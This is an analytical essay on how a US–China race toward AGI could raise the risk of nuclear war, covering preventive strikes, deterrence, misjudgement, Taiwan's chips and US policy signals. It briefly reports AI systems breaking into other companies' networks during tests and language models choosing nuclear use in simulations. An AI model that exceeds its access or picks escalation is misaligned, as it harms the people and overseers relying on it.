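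Participants who thought the first state to get AGI would gain an advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but undermine crisis stability with China. Those who worried more about AI safety preferred to seek an understanding with China, even if America lost some of its lead. The exercises suggest how a small group of advisers, under time pressure and unsure what the company had built, could push a government towards escalation, but they can't show how often a real president would choose force.

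Some analysts want the United States to prepare for an attack of its own. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the country might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its analyst Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, went further at an online event. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he urged American agencies to prepare for extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, and to work out what intelligence they would need to justify them. This advice comes from outside the government, and planning for a strike doesn't mean ordering one, but it still gives China's leaders a reason to fear an American attack before either country has AGI.

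## Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

An AI race could lead to nuclear war even if nobody attacked a data centre. A government that expected a rival's AI to take away its second-strike capability might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, or adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed). In a severe crisis, it might strike first, before it lost that capability.

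Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that a working group convened by RAND thought AI, combined with more sensors and more public data, could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. Edward Geist, who wrote *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* for RAND with Andrew Lohn, has since become a leading sceptic about whether AI could make a disarming strike work.

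### How AI might threaten nuclear forces

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through the noisy ocean. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because even other submarines struggle to detect them. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites that look for a submarine's wake, then send underwater drones to follow whatever it found. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "transparent ocean".

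A country trying to find its enemy's missile submarines would need a huge number of sensors and drones, some in waters the enemy patrols. The enemy could jam them or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and AI is better suited to finding these. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an algorithm. If AI narrowed the search area, an attacker would also need fewer warheads to cover it. But as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, a launcher can drive away after a sensor spots it and before a warhead arrives. Crews can also hide launchers in tunnels or under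 netting, or use decoy trucks to give the searcher more vehicles to follow, and none of these defenses requires advanced AI.

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. AI could help hackers find flaws in the systems that detect attacks and carry launch orders. But they couldn't test their malware on the real network, because the enemy might notice and mistake the test for the start of a war. States also keep several separate channels for sending launch orders, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

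Missile defence would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. But the side launching the missiles still has many ways around a defence. It can add decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors, or use missiles that change course in flight. It can also use other weapons, as Russia plans to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

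### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

Although Fearon's bargaining theory supplies much of the argument for a preventive war over AGI, he doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), in Perry World House and RAND's collection, starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, but it is too dangerous to invade as long as some of its weapons would survive. For the same reason, a country that became enormously rich through AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

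Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. AGI would change this only if it enabled a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. People and machines would have to carry out thousands of steps correctly, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Even a more intelligent planner would still have no data from real attempts. Fearon doubts that AGI could even estimate the chance of success reliably.

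An attacker would need extensive testing to be confident of destroying all of an enemy's mobile launchers. Suppose the enemy has 100, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. If that chance is 95%, the attacker has less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. At 99% the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%, the attacker would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since a single mistake about what a decoy looks like could spoil the attack on dozens of launchers.

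The defender can make the attacker's task harder still, even without AGI of its own:

- It can add decoys and other kinds of deception.
- It can make choices at random. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't know the result before the order goes out.
- It can isolate its command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.
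- It can deliver weapons by other means. If missile defences became perfect, a state might hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle small ones into its enemy's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

Fearon thinks cyberattacks on command systems would at best delay retaliation. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its enemy restored communications. He has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of leaders and commanders, but he suspects nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor concern.

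Fearon also accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. For example, one of his countermeasures, a bomb hidden near an enemy port, would make a disarming strike pointless, but it might go off by accident, and its discovery could start a war.

### Geist's limits on what computers can find

In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist goes further than Fearon and argues that some of the attacker's problems are impossible for any computer to solve. In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of the book, Lin explains two reasons why.

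Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and more data can't supply that theory because the new data may be wrong too.

The second is computational complexity, meaning how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. If a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks before and after they move, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in one picture with those in the other. A computer can still find the best match between two pictures quickly. Matching three or more sets of observations at once is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case. Speed matters because the answer is useless once the trucks have moved again. Extra sensors rule out some wrong answers, but they can also add work faster than anyone can add computing power.

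Lin admires the book but notes two limits to this argument. The argument applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may usually present easier problems. An approximate answer may also take far less computing than an exact one. Neither point would help an attacker much with a complete disarming strike, because the defender has a strong incentive to create the worst case, and if an approximate answer finds nine launchers out of ten, the tenth can still fire. But an approximate answer might be good enough for an attacker who only wanted to limit the damage from retaliation.

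AI could also help the defender hide. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which, according to Insight Turkey, would combine faked signals, radar deception and AI-generated images to mislead an enemy's sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the idea but warn that a state could use the same deceptions to mask its intentions.

### The case that AI could weaken deterrence

Fearon assumes that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Most academics agree, but the US government has long followed a policy of damage limitation, under which losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Partial successes can add up under this policy. Suppose a state has 300 warheads. An attack that destroys 90% of them leaves 30, and a missile defence that stops 90% of those lets three through. Whether the prospect of losing three cities would deter a president is a political question rather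 than a technical one.

The cost of countermeasures is also in dispute. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the high price of countermeasures has protected nuclear forces more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, building the defence makes no sense. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford thousands of interceptors in space and enough radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, while its rival would still pay the old prices for every new silo or submarine.

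More accurate missiles could also weaken moral restraint. Pimpale thinks they would let an attacker use much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

The figures don't fully support this forecast. In Pimpale's example, defence becomes cheaper than attack when the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Pimpale also uses the accounts of two rocket companies to show how much of their spending pays for intellectual work. If AI eliminated all their research and administrative costs, their expenses would fall by a factor of two or three, to between 31% and 51% of the present level. A tenfold cut would also need large savings in manufacturing and materials. Pimpale thinks some are possible, because much of the price of specialised parts pays for design and testing.

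Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly side with Fearon, but they are less sure that defenders will always adapt in time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines than is widely recognised, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter. The advantage was never enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a similar "window of vulnerability" with AI whenever one side's technology improves faster than the other side can respond.

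They also question whether leaders would use such an advantage. A president who heard that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would have to decide whether to believe it, and whether to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis. This makes a deliberate attack in peacetime unlikely but does little to reassure the Chinese government, which can't know what the AI has told the president.

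### How fear alone could raise the risk

Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could lead to nuclear war. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis or the first days of a war.

In peacetime, a government that doesn't attack can expect the peace to continue, so even a fairly successful first strike would be a disaster by comparison. But in a crisis, the enemy might attack first if the government waits.

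Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if its enemy struck first, 80 if it struck first itself and destroyed some of the enemy's weapons, and none if neither side attacked. To minimise its expected losses, it should strike only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the enemy is about to. Now suppose AI convinces its leaders that striking first would reduce the damage to 40. The threshold for striking then falls to 40%. The enemy knows this, so it has more reason to strike first too. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

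Fear also affects how leaders interpret warning signs. Suppose mobile launchers leave their bases before 99% of attacks, but also on 0.5% of crisis days when no attack is coming. Leaders who put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000 should raise their estimate to 17% when they see the launchers move. If they started at 1 in 100, they should raise it to 67%. A government with the 80% threshold would wait in both cases, but one with the 40% threshold would strike in the second.

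Steps that protect nuclear forces can look like preparations for an attack. A state that feared losing its launchers would move them out of their bases early in a crisis. It might also disable enemy satellites, a countermeasure Lalwani describes, but the enemy could take the sudden loss as the start of a first strike.

Governments might also make it easier to launch nuclear weapons. According to Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which summarises an analysis by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, governments that fear attacks on their command systems may reduce the steps needed to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might let more people order a launch in case AI-guided drones killed the president. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a code to stop them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes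 the case made by supporters of automation, who think such systems strengthen deterrence by guaranteeing retaliation. But these systems also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an American attack. An officer who trusted an AI warning system too much might not do the same. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that these promises have no agreed definitions or means of enforcement.

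Weaker nuclear powers may feel the most pressure to take these risks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to use AI dangerously if they are confident they could retaliate after a first strike, and suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States would. Rendall and colleagues think automation might also appeal to states that are losing ground. If so, some of the added risk would come from outside the rivalry between the leading AI powers.

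Some effects of AI could reduce the risk. Armed forces generally want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, which makes them cautious about automation. Faster analysis of sensor data could give leaders more time to check a warning. Fearon adds that if both sides feared their military systems had been hacked, each would be less confident that a complex attack would work. But the same doubts could make a government worry that its own forces wouldn't respond when needed, which would be a reason to use them early.

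### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

This route to war is most dangerous when leaders already believe in the threat but haven't yet protected their forces. The table gives rough orders of magnitude for how long different responses might take.

| Response | Time to take effect | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Higher alert, launch on warning, or letting more commanders launch | Hours to months | False alarms and unauthorised launches |
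| Netting, decoys and more frequent movement | Weeks to a few years | Road accidents, and rivals that mistake decoys for real launchers |
| More warheads and launchers | Several years | An arms race |
| New submarines, bunkers or delivery systems | A decade or more | Rivals may act before they are ready |

The fastest responses to this fear tend to be the most dangerous in a crisis. Netting and decoys are an important exception, and a government that prepared them early would have less need to raise its alert level. Larger changes to a nuclear force take much longer. China needed about seven years to double its arsenal, and the superpowers didn't both have secure forces until nearly two decades after the first Soviet nuclear test.

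AI could advance much faster than that. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress will likely happen in a decade if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. At that rate, a seven-year build-up would see about 70 years' worth of ordinary progress.

But the attacker would also need time to launch satellites, build interceptors and fit them into its military plans. According to Pimpale, the United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation until 2028. Rivals can watch such projects and begin to respond before they are finished.

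Advances in software are harder for rivals to detect. Winter-Levy points out that a state might suddenly get much better at analysing intelligence it already collects without its rivals knowing. If they suspected nothing, they would have no reason to panic, but also no reason to protect their forces. If they suspected an improvement that hadn't happened, the other government would find it hard to prove them wrong without revealing what its intelligence agencies can and can't see.

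People also often believe a technology can do more than it can. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes three stages in which people first expect too much of a technology, then trust it too little, and finally judge it about right, and it predicts that the danger to stability will be greatest in the first stage. Pimpale likewise thinks states may shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning before anyone has built the systems they fear.

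Fear could therefore peak before AGI even if the real threat to nuclear forces came later or never. Whether the risk then fell would depend partly on how governments had responded. Decoys and quieter submarines would make them safer, but a policy of launching on warning could long outlast the fear that prompted it. The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, 35 years after the end of the Cold War.

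## Misjudgement and existing disputes in the years before AGI

Two nuclear powers could go to war over an existing dispute in the years before AGI, even if neither was trying to stop the other from building AGI and neither feared for its own nuclear forces. AI could make such a war more likely, because it makes military strength harder to judge and can expose commanders to false information.

### How both sides can expect to win

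Two states disputing territory worth 100, each of which would lose 10 in a war, can agree on a split if both think their chances are even. Now suppose each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning. Each expects to gain 55 from a war, and no split of 100 can give both sides 55. If p₁ and p₂ are the two states' own estimates of their chances, no deal will satisfy both when:

p₁ + p₂ − 1 > total damage ÷ value of the territory

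The left side measures how overconfident the two states are between them. Here it is 0.3, and the limit is 0.2.

A nuclear war would do so much damage that overconfidence couldn't make it seem worthwhile. If the damage to each country were 500, the right side of the inequality would be 10, and the left can never be more than 1. But two overconfident governments might both choose a blockade or an air campaign that each expected to win before anyone used nuclear weapons.

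AI makes this kind of overconfidence more likely because its capabilities are hard to judge from outside. Analysts can count a rival's ships, tanks and warheads and work out what they can do, but with AI they can estimate little beyond the rival's computing power. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), experts dispute whether benchmarks measure AI accurately, and even a good benchmark would not show how a system would perform in battle. In Perry World House and RAND's collection, Miles Brundage writes that better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips.

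Rapid progress leads to larger errors in judging a rival's strength. Suppose two equally strong rivals each double their military AI capability every four months. Each knows its own current capability but only its rival's from a year ago, so each thinks it is eight times as strong as the other. If they improved by 5% a year instead, the same delay would cause an error of only 5%. Analysts can allow for the delay if they know how fast the rival is improving, but the rival has strong reason to keep that secret.

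AI Frontiers argues that the early stages of an arms race are the most dangerous, because leaders don't yet understand the new weapons. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but they favoured the defender. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. A similar mistake about AI might last until the first battle between two armed forces that rely on it.

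### The Chinese ship

A government can also be wrong about what a rival is doing. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

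CNN had four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report more closely just before the operation. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered the error, but in CNN's account the officials found it.

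Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains how the mistake got so far. The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and it combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, so they looked like those in any other report. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

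One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That view is understandable, but it is one person's judgement. China might have responded to a boarding by protesting or by seizing an American ship, and either response would still have been several steps from nuclear war. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, but this is true only in the sense that any armed clash between nuclear powers could.

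Biddle also points out that the error happened under direct human supervision. A promise to keep humans in control would therefore not have prevented it. A person asked the question, a person circulated the answer, and other people prepared to act on it. They had no reliable way to tell that the central claim came from a chatbot and that nobody had checked it. According to Schuler, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

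The incident is good evidence that today's AI can contribute to a dangerous confrontation between nuclear powers, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI. Neither government was acting on a belief that AGI was near, and the same mistake could have happened even if nobody were trying to build AGI. A more capable system might have identified the cargo correctly, or it might have made a rarer mistake that was harder to spot.

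One case also can't show whether AI makes intelligence less reliable overall, since analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots. Many critics blamed AI after an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school early in the war, but the sources in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed people. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators later found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that some of its systems did not share information.

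### Too much information in a crisis

The people who caught the error about the ship had time to investigate it. AI may leave people less time for this because it gives them much more to check. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, takes in more than 179 streams of data. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models increased the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson thinks they are losing the ability to check what they see.

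More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a military produces 1,000 intelligence reports a month, 2% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers miss 10% of those, so two bad reports get through. If AI halves the error rate but raises output to 5,000 reports a month, and the hurried reviewers miss 30% of the bad ones, 15 get through.

Reviewers may also become less careful as they come to trust the AI. Defense One (2026) described research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a chatbot's flattering answers gave its users false confidence. Neither finding comes from a military crisis, where officers have more training and more to lose than the people in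 these studies, but less time.

Leaders could also reject true information because they suspect it is fake. Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, warned in August that fakes made with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A government that can't tell a real video from a fake may ignore a genuine warning or dismiss evidence that its rival is standing down.

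A 1983 NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders enough that they readied real nuclear weapons. The American general Leonard Perroots worked out what was happening and advised against responding in kind. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that an AI might have chosen war in that situation. Nobody can know whether it would have, but Perroots's advice depended on a person looking past the alarming data and asking why the Soviets were behaving that way.

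AI Frontiers reports that governments have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm a nuclear attack and decide how to respond. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors, could reduce that to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea anyone suggests. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

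AI Frontiers confidently predicts that no leader will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It therefore dismisses simulations at King's College London in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons 95% of the time. It is probably right that leaders will keep the launch decision for themselves. But the ship incident shows that AI can influence a decision much earlier, by shaping what leaders believe has happened.

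### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps and Brundage both expect dangerous mistakes before AGI, but they disagree about whether slower progress would help. Kreps thinks the danger comes from the long period in which nobody is sure what anyone else has built. Governments that can't tell whether a rival's AI is for attack or defence will assume the worst and build up their own forces, which frightens the rival. Quick, visible progress would shorten this period.

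Her argument depends on three premises:

- Full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so there is a long period to shorten.
- Governments and leading companies can see roughly how well their rivals are doing. They would not need to see each other's code, but they would know about test results and the amount of computing power in use.
- AGI, once it arrives, will make crises easier to manage. It might predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, and rivals could compare their forecasts.

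RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* gives the third premise some support, arguing that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think about escalation and bargaining. Kreps accepts that her second premise is harder to secure. A country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't, and she thinks China might prefer secrecy. She also warns that AI forecasts could contain errors that grow worse as officials base one decision on another.

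Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Because he also thinks that AI is hard to make safe and secure, and that being first brings large rewards, he expects competitors to cut corners. As evidence, he notes that AI companies once held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 often gave outside testers only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did.

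One result could be a "flash war", in which two sides' automated systems react to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone can intervene. Something similar happened in stock markets in the "flash crash" of 2010. Brundage doubts that existing hotlines would be fast enough to stop a flash war. He also fears that a government might attack first because it expected AI to change the balance of power within weeks.

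The disagreement comes down to how much rapid progress raises the yearly risk. If rapid progress would bring AGI in 5 years and slow progress in 20, the fast route is safer only if its yearly risk is less than four times that of the slow route. Kreps and Brundage don't estimate this ratio, and the time until AGI is also uncertain.

Brundage expected rivalry to overcome the armed forces' caution about AI, and his account has held up well in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give AI models to all three million of the department's civilian and military staff. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported that Bradley was among those with doubts. The ship incident followed the kind of hasty adoption Brundage had warned about, although the immediate cause was a failure to check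 a chatbot's answer rather than a flaw in a company's testing of its model.

The incident partly supports Kreps too, because forces nearly acted on a misreading of another country's behaviour. But the uncertainty was about a ship's cargo, not China's progress in AI, so a faster and more visible race to AGI would not have resolved that uncertainty.

Her assumption about transparency has proved less accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI broke into other companies' networks during tests, as Biddle describes. Rivals can learn something from such disclosures about what the systems can do, but nothing about how armed forces use them. The public learned about the ship months later, and only because people talked to reporters anonymously.

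Visible progress can also cause alarm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, outsiders could download and test it. According to AI Frontiers, many Americans still called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that made Americans fear their country had fallen behind.

The main weakness in Kreps's case is now the timeline. A window of 15 to 30 years from 2025 opens in 2040, later than many people now expect AGI. If they are right, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one tries to shorten it. Governments would then gain little by hurrying but would still benefit from the visibility Kreps recommends.

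### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Taiwan is the existing dispute that an AI race is most likely to make worse. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States has never said for certain whether it would fight to defend it. Brundage notes that American chip designers such as NVIDIA rely on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands for most of the world's advanced AI computing power. A war over Taiwan would therefore affect the AI race even if neither side fought it for that reason.

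American export controls complicate the dispute. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls are imperfect, and Brundage cites a 2025 newspaper report that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around them.

If China can buy chips made in Taiwan, a war would cut off its own supply. The more effectively export controls block those purchases, the less China has to lose. A blockade that stopped chip exports would then mostly hurt American AI companies, and China could impose one without attacking the United States or capturing a factory. Capturing the factories would probably achieve much less, because they need foreign machines, materials and software to keep working.

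Several developments could change when China would prefer to act:

| Development | Reason to act sooner | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The United States tightens export controls | China loses less if Taiwan's exports stop | The controls may leak, or a later government may relax them |
| New factories open outside Taiwan | A blockade will soon do less harm to American AI | The United States may become less willing to fight for Taiwan |
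| China makes more of its own chips | China can already manage better without imports | It will be able to manage even better in a few years |
| AGI seems near | The American lead may soon be impossible to close | American companies may already have all the chips they need |

In the last row, the motive for a blockade is strongest when AGI looks close, but a blockade works best several years earlier. Stopping chip exports prevents companies from building new data centres but doesn't shut down the ones they have. Suppose American computing power doubles every year, and AGI needs four times as much as the country has today. A blockade now could keep American companies below that level, at least until they found other suppliers or better algorithms. A blockade in two years would be too late, because they would already have reached it.

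The same logic applies to the United States. As long as its companies depend on Taiwan, it could lose the AI race if China took the island, so it has more reason to fight. That might deter China, but only if China's leaders believe it. They may also misjudge how the fighting would go. Nobody has tested AI-guided drones and missiles in a war between great powers across a stretch of sea, so both governments could expect to win.

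The 2024 survey of nuclear experts gives a rough idea of how much the AI race might raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe. A forecaster with roughly its median views would see a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion and a 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe, rising to 10% if China invades. The chance of catastrophe without an invasion would then be about 3.3%. If the AI race raised the chance of invasion from 25% to 35%, the overall risk of catastrophe would rise from 5% to about 5.7%. If it left the chance of invasion unchanged but made both sides fight harder, so that an invasion carried a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, the overall risk would be 7.5%.

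## Whether governments treat AGI as a decisive prize

A government would deliberately attack an AI rival only if it believed that whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently and that second place is worth almost nothing. Believing only that AI is important gives a government little reason to start a war. Governments think semiconductors are important too, and they compete over them mainly with subsidies and export controls. RAND's researchers found that winner-take-all beliefs drive preventive attack, so it matters a great deal which governments hold them.

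A government that thinks AI matters greatly will spread it through the economy, sell it abroad and accept being second in some areas, whereas one that thinks the first to AGI wins permanently will hurry, keep its work secret and deny its rivals anything useful, even if its other aims suffer greatly. Whether leaders see AGI as a decisive prize therefore shows more in what they give up for AI than in how highly they speak of it.

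### What would count as evidence

The table lists six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it would look like if leaders expected a decisive advantage | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Leaders say that second place is worthless, or suddenly stop discussing AI | Domestic politics, or a wish to please investors |
| Official strategies | A target date for AGI and a plan for using a lead or surviving a rival's | Agencies competing for money and attention |
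| Budgets | The state pays for a crash programme and cuts other things to do it | Ordinary industrial policy |
| Secrecy and state control of labs | Security clearances, guarded sites and an end to published research | Fear of crime, theft or accidents |
| Export policy | A complete ban on useful chips, whatever it costs exporters | Trade disputes or general military rivalry |
| Military planning | Orders to prepare attacks on a rival's AI projects and to defend one's own | Routine planning for unlikely wars |

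The order roughly follows how much a government would lose by acting this way if it didn't believe AGI was a decisive prize. Suppose an observer is 20% confident that a leader believes this. If leaders who believe it are 1.3 times as likely as others to call AI a race, hearing a leader do so should raise the observer's confidence only to about 25%. If believers are ten times as likely as others to fund a crash programme, seeing one should raise it to 71%.

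The Manhattan Project is a rough yardstick for a crash programme. At its peak it took about 0.4% of American economic output. The same share today would be about $125 billion a year in the United States and $80 billion in China. American technology companies already spend more than $125 billion a year on data centres without a government order. The lack of a state programme is therefore weaker evidence now than it would have been in 1942 that the US government doubts AGI would be a decisive prize.

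Secrecy can also reveal a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

### The United States

Chorev and Predd (2025) wrote in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that Washington and Beijing had both made global leadership in AI a strategic imperative, and that leading companies in both countries were racing to AGI. The distinction between government and company goals matters because only governments can order an attack. It is easy to miss, especially in the United States, where company executives talk about AGI far more than officials do.

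Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the stronger belief, that the first country to achieve AGI will gain a durable and possibly permanent lead, as the dominant view in Washington's AI policy circles. Its author, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, questions that view. A Lowy Institute commentator also doubts that either country could get far enough ahead, because China is behind the United States but not by years.

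In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission presumably expected more from AGI than higher productivity, since it compared the effort to building the atomic bomb. But it can't spend money or set policy, and two years later the United States has no publicly known programme of this kind.

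The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a race for global dominance in which the prize is the largest AI ecosystem. Having it would let the United States set technical standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan does not make AGI a goal. It encourages companies to export American AI to friendly countries and to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that thought AI was about to become a decisive weapon would probably not want companies to give it away.

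One part of the plan, which directs the Pentagon to arrange priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency, fits the stronger belief better. However, the armed forces have similar arrangements with airlines and shipping companies, so this provision doesn't by itself show that the government expects AGI to decide which country dominates.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials by using AI with government laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data. It sounds more like what the commission wanted, because the order compares its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. But the mission is meant to apply AI to science, not to be the first to build AGI, and the order itself provided no new money.

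Congress mentioned AGI by name in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, which must study how AGI might develop and what rivals might do with it, and report in January 2027. This shows that some legislators take the possibility seriously enough to want a plan, but thought the Pentagon could take a year to study it.

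### What American chip sales suggest

Export policy is the best public test of whether American leaders see AGI as a decisive prize, because the government has to choose between immediate revenue and a future lead over China. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip, then its second most powerful, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Suppose such sales were worth $10 billion to the United States, and its leaders valued avoiding permanent subordination to China at $10 trillion. The sales would then make sense only if they raised China's chance of winning the AGI race by less than 0.1 percentage points.

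Supporters of the sales could answer that the sales lower that chance, because Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to help Chinese manufacturers improve their own. A government that held the stronger belief could still sell the H200 for that reason, but it would be gambling heavily on an indirect effect. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

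In November 2026 the Commerce Department reversed course and tightened the rules again, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 is still the best chip that China may buy. The tightening would fit a government that had come to see AI as more decisive, but it also came amid spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, which would have made any administration want to look strict.

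### What Trump and his officials say

In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. Taken literally, this means that AI is a decisive prize. But he didn't explain what winning would mean, and he was resisting calls to slow AI development at the time, when such a slogan was politically useful.

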